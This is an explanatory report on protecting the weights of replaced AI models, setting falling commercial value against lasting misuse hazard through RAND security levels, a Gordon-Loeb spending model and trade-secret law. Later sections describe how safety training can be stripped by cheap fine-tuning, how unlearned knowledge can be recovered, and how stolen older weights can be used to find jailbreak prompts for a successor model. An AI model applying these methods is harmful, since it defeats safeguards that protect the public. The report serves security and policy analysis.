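# Protecting the weights of replaced AI models: fading commercial value and lasting misuse hazard

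## What model weights are and why companies guard them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A training program runs the model on huge amounts of text or other data and adjusts the numbers, a little at a time, to improve the model's answers. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, typically has billions of weights. The finished weights are stored in computer files, and anyone who has those files can run and modify the model.

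The companies that build the most capable models mostly keep their weights secret. If a copy were stolen, they could lose money or their lead over competitors, and the thief could use the model to attack computer systems or to get help with a biological weapon. Both the commercial reason and the public safety reason apply to a new model. When the developer releases a better one and customers switch to it, the old model's market value falls. But the old model can still do everything it could before, so the developer has to decide how carefully to keep guarding its weights.

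### Copies, and who may have one

RAND, an American research organisation, focused its study *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) on these files because they hold the results of everything expensive about developing an advanced model: computing power, training data and algorithmic work. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids all these expenses and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

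Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that running and retraining the largest models takes substantial hardware and expertise, so the danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. But a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and pass the altered copy to people who couldn't have done it themselves.

Nobody can recall model weights once they have been copied. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual misusers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review. But anyone who has saved the files can still run them or post them elsewhere. RAND knew of at least one irreversible leak of a then-leading model, or two on a looser count, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The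 *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly documented case of confirmed weight theft as of December 2025.

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, so customers can reach the model only through an app or a programming interface. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, whatever its licence. Open weights let researchers study a model directly, and let people adapt it or run it on private data without sending that data to a company. But a developer who releases the weights loses the control that a closed model allows, such as screening requests, banning abusive users and fixing a flaw for everyone at once. Those controls run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy of the weights. The copy does retain the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples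 can undo it. Stolen closed weights are therefore about as easy to misuse as open ones.

A developer can publish closed weights at any time, but cannot take them back once they are public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight policy, describes open-weight models as coming with "no undo button".

### From launch to archive

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In August it released a more capable successor, Claude Opus 4.1, which made Opus 4 a replaced model. Customers could still buy access to Opus 4 for another ten months. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, the company deprecated Opus 4 on 14 April 2026, meaning that the model still worked but Anthropic no longer recommended it and had set a date for its withdrawal. On 15 June it became a retired model, one that the developer no longer offers to customers, and requests to it began to fail. This date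 applies only to the platforms Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud set their own schedules, so a model can still be on sale on one platform after it has been retired on another.

Anthropic retires models because serving them is expensive. It explained in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that cost and complexity grow roughly in line with the number of models it keeps available. Storing the weights is cheap by comparison, and in the same document Anthropic promised to preserve those of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. If it has kept that promise, the weights of Opus 4 are now in an archive, though the promise doesn't specify how secure that archive must be.

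A developer could also publish the weights of an old model, as xAI has done with some older Grok models, or delete them. Publication can't be undone, for the reasons above, and neither can deletion if no copy survives.

### Protection tiers

Companies sort assets into protection tiers, and each tier sets the security controls its assets must have. RAND's scale for model weights has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, ranked by how strong an attacker the developer can withstand. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

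| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Examples of controls that RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Software interfaces that make copying hard, an insider threat programme |
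| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. This is one specialist's guess, since the companies do not publish their levels.

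RAND's scale relates controls to attackers, but RAND explicitly left open which model needs which level. Developers try to fill this gap with their own safety frameworks, which usually tie stronger protection to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are an example, though their names can be confused with RAND's. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) covers criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not insiders who already have access to the systems that handle the weights, an exception that RAND's SL3 does not make.

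### Two reasons for the same locks

Companies guard model weights for commercial and public-safety reasons. A developer would lose money or competitive position if it lost its weights, and their theft or release could harm other people. RAND treated the commercial motive as the older one and public safety as an addition, accompanied by the worry that future models might matter to national security.

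Claude Opus 4 is a clear example of a model whose weights are guarded to prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model did much better than its predecessor on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for stronger protection, so it applied that protection as a precaution. Getting help with such a weapon would take many exchanges over a long period, and Anthropic was concerned that someone who stole the weights could run the model on outside machines and have those exchanges unmonitored.

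The controls that Anthropic described include requiring a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights, automatically limiting how long that access lasts, and capping the flow of data out of the systems that store the weights. The cap exploits the size of the files, which can reach terabytes for frontier models. A company that cared only about profit would want all these measures for a new flagship model. The same controls protect against competitors and terrorists, because in either case the harm begins when somebody copies the files. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, accordingly gives a single justification for encrypting weights and restricting access to them, which is that doing so reduces unauthorised retrieval, replication or misuse of proprietary models.

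Even for a flagship model, the controls needed to protect the weights against a determined state can cost more than the company's own losses from a theft would warrant. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially.

When a company releases a successor, the commercial reason for protecting the older model's weights weakens, but the misuse reason remains. Opus 4 became less valuable to Anthropic after Opus 4.1 went on sale, and its value fell again with each later model. The test results that had led Anthropic to strengthen the model's protection did not change. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 measures if it found that the model was below the capability threshold, a condition that does not depend on the model's age or sales. These conclusions follow from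 the two rationales and are not evidence that any company has weakened its security.

Public promises have not always separated the commercial reasons for guarding weights from the danger of misuse. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out voluntary commitments by several AI companies. Its security aims were to prevent misuse, reduce risks to society and protect national security. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* notes that American officials had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading models. Yet the third commitment set a commercial standard for protection. The companies agreed to treat unreleased weights "as core intellectual property for their business", and to run a programme for detecting insider threats "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets".

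Read strictly, this standard is demanding, because a company must protect any weights within its scope the way it protects its best secrets, even if they no longer rank among those secrets. But the scope is unclear. It covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the standard permanently covers every stronger model since then. If the frontier moves, a model drops out once more powerful ones are on the market, which has usually happened by the time it is replaced. "Unreleased" is also unclear, since it could mean that nobody has published the weights or that nobody has launched the model. RAND avoided the first ambiguity by defining a frontier model by its standing when it was developed, so later models don't change its status.

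### Misuse hazard and marginal hazard

The danger of an old model in the wrong hands may be better measured by expected harm than by market value. Misuse hazard is the expected harm from malicious use of the weights if they left the developer's control. Marginal hazard is the part of that harm beyond what attackers could do with tools they already have.

Suppose a household keeps a long ladder in an unlocked garden. If burglars with access to it would use it for ten break-ins a year, its misuse hazard is ten break-ins a year. If nine of those would have happened anyway, because other gardens hold ladders nearly as long, its marginal hazard is one. If the household then buys a longer ladder and locks it in the garage, neither figure changes, because the old ladder still reaches the same windows and burglars can't get to the new one. If the neighbours start leaving longer ladders outside, the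 old ladder's marginal hazard shrinks towards zero.

A developer's new closed-weight flagship can wipe out the commercial value of its old model without giving attackers anything they can freely run. The old model's marginal hazard falls when attackers can get tools of similar power, such as open-weight models, and it falls further if society's defences improve. Such tools can become available quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* put the lag at only several months.

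This way of counting comes from the debate over open models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing technology. The same measure can be applied to closed weights that might be stolen, but it is hard to calculate. Kapoor and colleagues found the research of the time insufficient to establish the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and two years later Tse and colleagues reported that most evaluations still made no systematic comparison with existing tools. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI nevertheless already uses a comparison with open-weight models to exempt some models from its security commitment.

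Judging each release of model weights only by the risk it adds can let the total risk grow too high. If each developer releases a model only slightly more capable than the best one already available, no single release adds much risk, but together they can eventually give malicious users dangerous capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to boiling a frog and recommends first setting a tolerable level of total risk, then measuring each release against it.

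Anthropic removed Opus 4 from its own platforms in June 2026. Suppose its weights now have no commercial value to competitors but could still help someone do serious harm. Which protection tier should they have if public safety is the only remaining reason to protect them?

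## How a replaced model loses commercial value, and what that does to its security budget

A company that cares only about its own finances will decide how much to spend on a model's security by how much a theft would cost it. That cost falls once the company has released a successor and customers have switched to it, so the company would spend less on securing the old model.

### Better and cheaper successors

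Customers leave an old model mainly because a better one is available. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* points out that competition can force a company to replace a model before it has earned back its development cost. Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPT-5 Margin*, a news report on that analysis, says OpenAI replaced GPT-5 after four months, too soon to recover what it had spent on research and development.

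Customers also seem to notice when one company's models fall behind another's. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes largely to a period when its models compared poorly with competitors'. This is a commentator's interpretation, and seasonal demand may also have contributed.

If somebody steals a model, its developer loses future income, and how much depends on what the model can still earn. Any costs the developer never recovered were already lost before the theft.

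Even customers who don't need a better model have a reason to switch, because newer models do the same work for much less. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell more slowly for game puzzles (7- to 10-fold a year) and faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

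The price of a given level of performance falls fastest at first. Roodman and Bye found that it falls 75-fold a year when that level is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology drive the price down. So a model can lose much of its pricing power within months of launch.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the fall at five- to tenfold a year and attributed about threefold a year to more efficient algorithms. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the price of the cheapest GPT-4-class model fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. Mozilla tracks list prices, while Roodman and Bye track the cost of reaching a test score, so their figures need not match. Prices can also rise, as when the Chinese developer DeepSeek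 at least doubled its output prices in August 2026. But even if prices fall only threefold a year, a capability that sells for a dollar today will sell for about 11 cents in two years, and at 13-fold a year it will sell for less than one cent.

A developer can't easily cut the price of a replaced model to match a falling market price. The model's weights are fixed, so it needs about as much computation for each answer as it did at launch, although better chips and serving software help somewhat. Its successors can be designed to need less. The economist Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that frontier models are quickly becoming more capable, and also cheaper to run at any given level of performance, which protects leading companies from open-weight competitors. The same trend means a developer's new models can undercut its old ones.

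Open-weight models put further pressure on a replaced model's price because they reach the same capabilities within months and usually cost less. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability, which is all an old set of weights can offer.

The developer also has to pay to keep an old model on sale. Anthropic's serving costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it offers, so a model with few remaining customers can become a financial burden even if those customers like it. Retirement is therefore a sign that a model no longer earns enough to justify serving it, though some customers might still be willing to pay. Anthropic acknowledges that some people find a particular model especially useful even when more capable ones exist, and it is exploring ways to keep selected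 models available after retirement as costs come down.

### What old weights are still worth

Some of the remaining value comes from customers who have built their software around one model and would have to redo some of their instructions and testing for a new one. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, while the costs of switching supplier don't fade in the same way. Taken literally, that leaves between a sixteenth and a quarter of a lead after two years.

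But stealing a model's weights wouldn't give a thief most of this loyalty. PitchBook's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which companies have built into the systems they use to test and release software. A thief with the weights of an old Claude model wouldn't have the tool or its contracts and customer support. Anthropic would keep most of those customers after a theft, so they add little to its potential loss.

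A competitor that obtained a replaced model's weights might learn how the developer builds its models. The weights reveal much of the model's architecture, and experiments on the model could give clues about its training data and methods. How much anyone could reconstruct is uncertain, because weights don't record the training that produced them. The clues would be most valuable if the developer still used the same methods for its current flagship, since stealing the old model could then expose part of what makes the new one competitive. This value fades as the developer changes its methods or competitors discover them independently.

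A competitor could also use the old model to train a new one. In distillation, engineers collect many answers from one model and train another to imitate them. Paying customers can try this through a programming interface, but the developer can limit their requests or close their accounts. With the stolen weights, a competitor could produce as many answers as its computers allowed. It could also see the probability the model assigned to every possible next word, which gives the new model more to learn from than the finished text. Or it could instead continue training the stolen model.

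The commercial damage from stolen weights depends on who has them. A company with a better model would gain little from distilling a replaced one. A company further behind might save years of work, but very little if it could download an open-weight model of similar quality.

### Trade-secret law follows commercial value

In the United States, the owner of a trade secret can sue someone who steals it, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. These protections apply only while the information meets the legal definition. Under section 1839 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2021), the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. The information must also have "independent economic value, actual or potential" that comes from other people not knowing it and not being able to readily find it out by proper means. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from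 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, lists secrecy, reasonable measures and economic value as three separate requirements.

A closed-weight model in an archive is still secret, but its economic value becomes harder to prove as better and cheaper models appear. The statute's definition helps the developer because it sets no minimum value and includes "potential" value, and an unsold model might still be useful to somebody. Until 2016, the test was whether the information was known to "the public". According to Counsel Stack, a legal reference site, Congress then changed the test to whether the information was known to someone else who could profit from disclosing or using it. A developer could therefore point to a small competitor that couldn't afford to train such a model itself, even if the industry's leaders would have no use for it.

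On a plain reading of the legal definition of a trade secret, a retired model's weights would no longer qualify if nobody could make money from having them, even if they could help a terrorist make a weapon. Trade-secret law protects the commercial interest in a model and protects the public only as a side effect.

The requirement of reasonable measures gives a developer some reason to keep guarding old weights. If the developer stopped, a thief's lawyers could argue that the weights were neither valuable nor properly protected. But measures that satisfy a court may be far weaker than those needed to stop a state-backed attacker. A lawsuit also comes after the theft, when copies may already be impossible to recover.

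### The Gordon-Loeb model of security spending

In 2002, the accounting researchers Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a widely used model of how much a firm should spend on information security. The model weighs the cost of security against the losses that security prevents.

Let L be the firm's loss if a theft succeeds, and v the probability of a theft if the firm spends nothing. Let z be its security spending, and a the effectiveness of that spending. In one version of the model, the probability of theft falls to v/(az + 1). The firm then chooses z to make its total expected cost as low as possible:

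vL/(az + 1) + z

The first term is the expected loss from theft, which falls as the firm spends more. The second is the spending itself. The total is lowest when one more dollar of security prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens when vaL/(az + 1)² = 1. Solving for z gives:

z = (√(vaL) − 1)/a

If vaL is 1 or less, even the first dollar prevents no more than a dollar of expected loss, so the firm spends nothing.

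Suppose v is 0.2, meaning a 20% chance of theft with no security spending, and a is 0.5 per $1 million. The first $2 million of spending then halves the chance of theft to 10%, and halving it again takes another $4 million. Suppose also that a theft would do $1 billion of harm to other people, whatever the model's age. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real developer.

| Developer's own loss from a theft | Best spending for the developer | Chance of theft at that spending | Expected harm to others | Best spending for society |
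|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $18 million | 2% | $20 million | $26 million |
| $100 million | $4.3 million | 6% | $63 million | $19 million |
| $10 million | Zero | 20% | $200 million | $18 million |

The last column adds the $1 billion of outside harm to the developer's own loss before calculating the best level of spending. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) extended their model to include outside harm this way in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*.

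In this example, the security spending that is best for the developer falls from $18 million when the model is new to nothing by the last row, while the amount that is best for society falls by less than a third. The expected harm to others grows tenfold, although the model has not changed. Even when the model is new, the developer spends about $8 million too little, but its commercial interest still justifies most of the spending the public needs.

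The gap would be smaller if the harm to others also declined. If attackers could get most of the same help from other tools, the theft might add only $100 million of harm instead of $1 billion. With a $10 million loss to the developer, the best level of security spending for society would then be about $4.6 million. So whether to keep a replaced model under the strictest protection depends on how much hazard remains, and its commercial decline alone doesn't justify doing so.

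The zero in the last row also depends heavily on the chosen numbers. If each dollar spent guarding archived weights bought ten times as much protection, the developer would spend about $430,000 on the same model. That small budget would cut the chance of theft by more than two-thirds, to 6%.

Real security spending changes less smoothly than in the formula. RAND's security levels are packages of controls, and a company can't buy only part of an isolated network. A developer might keep a model's protection unchanged for years while the model lost value, then remove several controls at once when it moved the model to a lower level.

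The chance of an attack can also change as a model ages. A thief who wants to sell a competing product will probably go after the newest weights, so an old model should attract fewer commercial thieves. Someone who wants help with a weapon may settle for any model that is good enough, particularly if it is easier to steal. The number of attackers could therefore fall while the most dangerous ones remain.

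### Why a real company might keep spending

The example assumes that the developer ignores all harm to others, but lawsuits, bad publicity and government action can make a company bear part of that harm. The formula can include this by adding a share of the $1 billion to the developer's own loss. For the old model in the last row, a 1% share raises the developer's best spending from zero to about $0.8 million, and a 10% share raises it to $4.6 million. A 50% share raises it to about $12 million, still well below the $18 million that would be best for society.

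Lawsuits may recover only a small share of the losses from an attack. Victims would probably have to show that the stolen model contributed to the attack and that the developer had been careless, which could be difficult if the attacker ran the model on private computers and the developer has no logs. A company also can't pay out more than it has, which limits how much a small developer stands to lose. This limit matters less for the largest companies. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion.

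The threat to a company's reputation may last much longer than the model's sales. If an attacker used a stolen Claude model to kill people, the news coverage would name Anthropic whether or not the model had been retired. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it had to describe the main risks to investors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company listed the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among them and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A publicly traded company could lose more from a scandal than it could have lost when the model was new. The reputational part of L may therefore grow as income from the model disappears.

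Regulatory action over one product can threaten other parts of a company's business. SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's technology, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Those investigations did not concern stolen weights, but if regulators responded to a theft in the same way, the penalty could far exceed what an old model was worth.

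A company may also choose to spend more on security than its financial interest requires. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. The company must balance its stockholders' financial interests with those of people materially affected by its conduct and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose a majority of the directors. After the share sale, a company organised by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other stockholder matters.

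This structure makes it easier for Anthropic's directors to resist investors who want to cut an unprofitable security programme. But it doesn't determine how much they should spend on old weights, and a duty to balance several interests leaves them a lot of discretion. This reasoning doesn't cover developers with a more conventional structure.

The most practical way to protect old weights may be to keep them in the same security system as the new ones. Suppose a developer stores a flagship worth $1 billion to it with an old model worth $10 million, so that one successful attack would expose both. In the example above, the developer's best spending on the whole system is about $18.1 million, and the old model adds only $0.1 million of that. The old model gets the same protection as the flagship at almost no extra cost, and removing it would save the developer very little.

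That changes if the developer moves the old weights somewhere else, because the flagship's security budget would no longer cover them automatically. The separate store needs its own controls and staff, and somebody has to approve the expense for a model that no longer brings in money. A well-designed archive could still be safer than a system that many employees use every day.

### Inference, not a record of company behaviour

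The prediction that developers will guard replaced models less carefully is an inference from their incentives, not a description of what any particular company has done. Outsiders can't tell whether a model's protection weakened after it was replaced unless they know the controls at both times. A leak of an older model doesn't prove that its developer had reduced security, so the leak of an older Mistral model in early 2024 is ambiguous evidence.

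To test the prediction, an auditor would need to see which controls applied to a model at launch, which apply now and why the developer changed them. A smaller security budget alone could mislead the auditor, because the developer might need to spend less after shutting down the servers that ran the model, removing most employees' access and keeping fewer copies.

Security could also get worse without anyone deciding to reduce it. A developer might improve the systems that hold its current flagship model but leave archived weights on older ones, or forget a copy that a research team made for testing. If it improved security across the whole company instead, an old model could be better protected than it was at launch.

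## Why a replaced model can stay dangerous

A replaced model's weights stay the same, but the harm that malicious people could do with them can grow or shrink. That harm depends partly on things outside the model, such as the price of computers, the software that attackers connect to the model and how well their targets are defended.

### Three factors

The misuse hazard of a set of weights is roughly the product of three factors:

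H = N × u × D

N is the number of malicious actors who could obtain and run the model if its weights left the developer's control. The uplift, u, is how much having the weights raises an average actor's chance of success, compared with having no AI model. D is the average harm from a successful attack. For simplicity, each actor makes one attempt.

Suppose 100 actors could run a model at launch, the model raises each one's chance of success by 2 percentage points, and each success does $50 million of harm. The misuse hazard is then 100 × 0.02 × $50 million, or $100 million. The table applies some invented changes to this example while the weights stay the same. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it.

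| What has changed | Actors | Uplift | Harm per success | Misuse hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (launch) | 100 | 2 points | $50 million | $100 million |
| Cheaper hardware lets more actors run the model | 300 | 2 points | $50 million | $300 million |
| Better tools double the uplift | 300 | 4 points | $50 million | $600 million |
| Defenders fix most of the weaknesses it can exploit | 300 | 0.5 points | $50 million | $75 million |
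| Victims learn to recover faster | 300 | 0.5 points | $25 million | $38 million |

The hazard rises sixfold and then falls to less than half its original level. If the defenders in this example never acted, the hazard would stay at $600 million, no matter how old the model became.

Averages can hide large differences between actors. A more exact estimate would multiply each actor's uplift by the harm that actor would do, then add up the results. A state's weapons programme may gain little from a model because it already employs experts, and an amateur may gain little because the remaining steps are still too hard. Someone with moderate skill might gain most. One actor who could start an epidemic can also add more to the total than hundreds who want to commit fraud.

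N, the number of actors who can run the model, depends on what a thief does with the weights. An intelligence service that keeps its copy secret adds one actor, while a thief who posts the files online adds everyone with suitable hardware. The formula doesn't include the chance of theft, which depends on the developer's security.

### More people can run the same weights

A model with 400 billion weights needs 800 gigabytes of computer memory to hold them if each weight takes up 16 bits. Rounding every weight to 4 bits, known as quantisation, cuts that to 200 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) describe quantisation as one of several changes that anyone with the weights can make without the developer's help or knowledge.

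Better chips and serving software also make an old model cheaper to run, though probably by less than the 13-fold yearly fall in prices that Roodman and Bye measured. Much of that fall can come from new models that need less computation, which doesn't help somebody running the old weights.

Criminals can also use other people's computers, so an attacker may not have to buy the hardware to run a stolen model. In October 2026, intruders broke into development machines at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for businesses, and used them for their own computing job. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes this as the second of two attacks on the company that month. The case isn't evidence that the intruders ran a stolen model.

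In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged it highly likely that the spread of AI-enabled tools would give more state and non-state groups the means to break into computer systems. This forecast covers AI tools in general. Fewer people will want to run old weights than will be able to, because an attacker who can download a newer and smaller model of equal ability has little reason to struggle with an old one.

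### Old weights with new tools

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a network with one, somebody has to connect it to software, often called an agent framework, that runs its commands, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. A better framework can record what has already failed, split a job among many copies of the model, or give it access to specialised hacking tools. An attacker using a newer framework can therefore get better results from the same weights than anyone could when the model was launched.

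There is some evidence that this surrounding software matters a great deal. After studying how people misuse its models, Anthropic concluded that orchestration, meaning how well people organise the AI's work, has replaced technical skill as the dividing line between low-risk and high-risk actors. If so, a moderately capable model in a good framework could be more useful to an attacker than a stronger model used as a chatbot.

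An old model may not need to carry out a whole attack to be dangerous. In tests described in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model built on the progress another had already made against the same target, which saved time and money. RAND warned that agents might similarly exploit systems that had been only partly repaired after an earlier attack. An attacker might use an expensive model for the hardest step and an old one for the rest.

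Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can also improve old weights. The examples might be records of successful attacks or answers written by a newer model. Fine-tuning can make an old model better at a particular job, but the model will probably still lack much of the general ability of a good new one.

A safety test at launch measures the model with the tools available at the time. Toh and Jain argue that the results don't carry over to modified copies, because people can retrain the model, merge it with others or build it into an agent, and nobody has to test the modified version before using it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends testing open-weight models after malicious fine-tuning, but adds that it remains unclear how to estimate their worst-case behaviour rigorously. The same problem applies to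 closed weights that somebody might steal. A test that a retired model passed three years ago is weaker evidence of safety than one it passes today.

### Refusals are easy to remove

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned most of what it knows. This refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves much of that knowledge in place. An attacker who has the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies with harmful requests.

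Toh and Jain summarise several experiments that weakened or removed models' safety training. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion weights, for less than $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues did something similar with roughly 100 training examples. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless examples could weaken a model's safety training, so a user might damage it by accident.

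Lermen and colleagues kept the cost down with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A block of 8,192 by 8,192 weights contains about 67 million numbers. LoRA can represent a change to that block as the product of two smaller blocks, one 8,192 by 8 and the other 8 by 8,192, which together contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.2% of the original. The attacker trains only these two blocks and adds their product to the original weights.

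These experiments date from 2023 and 2024, but newer defences have not solved the problem. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute confirmed in 2025 that a few dozen training examples could still remove safeguards within minutes.

Many companies let paying customers fine-tune closed models through a programming interface, and researchers have used this access to remove safeguards, including from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. *The Open-Weight Paradox* uses this evidence to argue against relying on restrictions on open weights, since restricting downloads would not prevent such attacks. Toh and Jain reply that the company can at least detect an attack through its interface and cut off the customer.

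When a developer stops offering a model, customers can no longer use the developer's service to fine-tune it or try to trick it into answering harmful requests. The remaining danger is that somebody will obtain the weights. A retired model can therefore be safer than it was while on sale, even if its weights have become easier to misuse, but it loses this advantage if somebody obtains them.

### Why dangerous knowledge is hard to take out

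A developer might try to make an old model safer through unlearning, which means removing its dangerous knowledge instead of teaching it to refuse. Researchers typically train the model to give useless answers about topics such as dangerous pathogens, while checking that it still answers other questions correctly.

A model's knowledge of a subject is spread across a great many weights, and what it has learned about growing a dangerous virus overlaps with ordinary microbiology. It is therefore hard to train away enough of the dangerous knowledge to stop a determined attacker without making the model less useful to doctors and biologists.

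It is also hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. A model may fail a test because the information is gone or because the new training has made it harder to bring out. To find out which, a researcher can retrain the model on some of the missing facts and then test it on others. If the model answers those correctly, it had kept the information. An attacker who knows some of the facts can use the same method to recover others.

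Developers have more success if they keep dangerous material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which this filtering was 10 times more effective than defences added after training at preventing adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to bring out harmful abilities. Filtering may also remove some useful abilities, and it can't stop an attacker from supplying the missing information later, as new training data or as documents for the model to read.

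Filtering training data does not make an existing model safer. The developer would have to train a new model on the filtered data, at close to the original cost, and the old weights would remain as dangerous as before unless the developer deleted every copy. Some newer models may be safer to archive because their developers filtered the data or tested maliciously fine-tuned versions before release, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models. For models developed without such precautions, developers still depend mainly on keeping the weights secure.

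### Clues to weaknesses in the successor

An old model's weights may also help someone attack the model that replaced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones.

An attacker can use the weights of a replaced model to search for prompts that make its successor, the current flagship, ignore its safety training. Trying thousands of prompts on the flagship would be slow and might get the attacker's account closed. An attacker who has the older model's weights can test as many prompts on it as the hardware allows, and can calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely. The attacker then tries only the best few on the flagship.

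An attack developed on the old model works on its successor only if the two share the weakness. A successor built from the same base model, with similar safety training, is more likely to share it than one with a new design. The risk should therefore be greatest soon after the replacement and fade as the developer's methods change. While the risk lasts, theft of the old model could also expose the developer's current customers, so the developer has more commercial reason to guard it than the old model's sales would suggest.

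### How patching erodes an old model's usefulness

Other changes make an old model less dangerous, which is easiest to see in computer security. An attacker can use a model to find or exploit software flaws, but defenders can search for the same flaws and patch them. Once everyone has installed the patch for a flaw, a model's ability to exploit that flaw no longer helps an attacker.

Newer models can speed up the fixing of software flaws because defenders use them too. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The team behind Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also reports Horne's view that AI is helping people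 find and fix such flaws faster than ever. If a new model finds most of the flaws that its predecessor could have found, the predecessor becomes less useful to attackers.

But a patch protects only the computers on which somebody installs it. Suppose a fraction q of organisations still have a certain flaw and an attacker tries n of them at random. The chance of finding at least one vulnerable target is:

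1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% of organisations remain vulnerable, an attacker who tries 100 of them has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that is. If only 1% do, the chance is 63%, but trying 500 raises it above 99% again. An AI agent can make those additional attempts with little extra effort. Patching therefore protects the organisations that do it and can stop an attacker who wants to break into a particular bank, but it does much less to stop a criminal who will steal from anyone.

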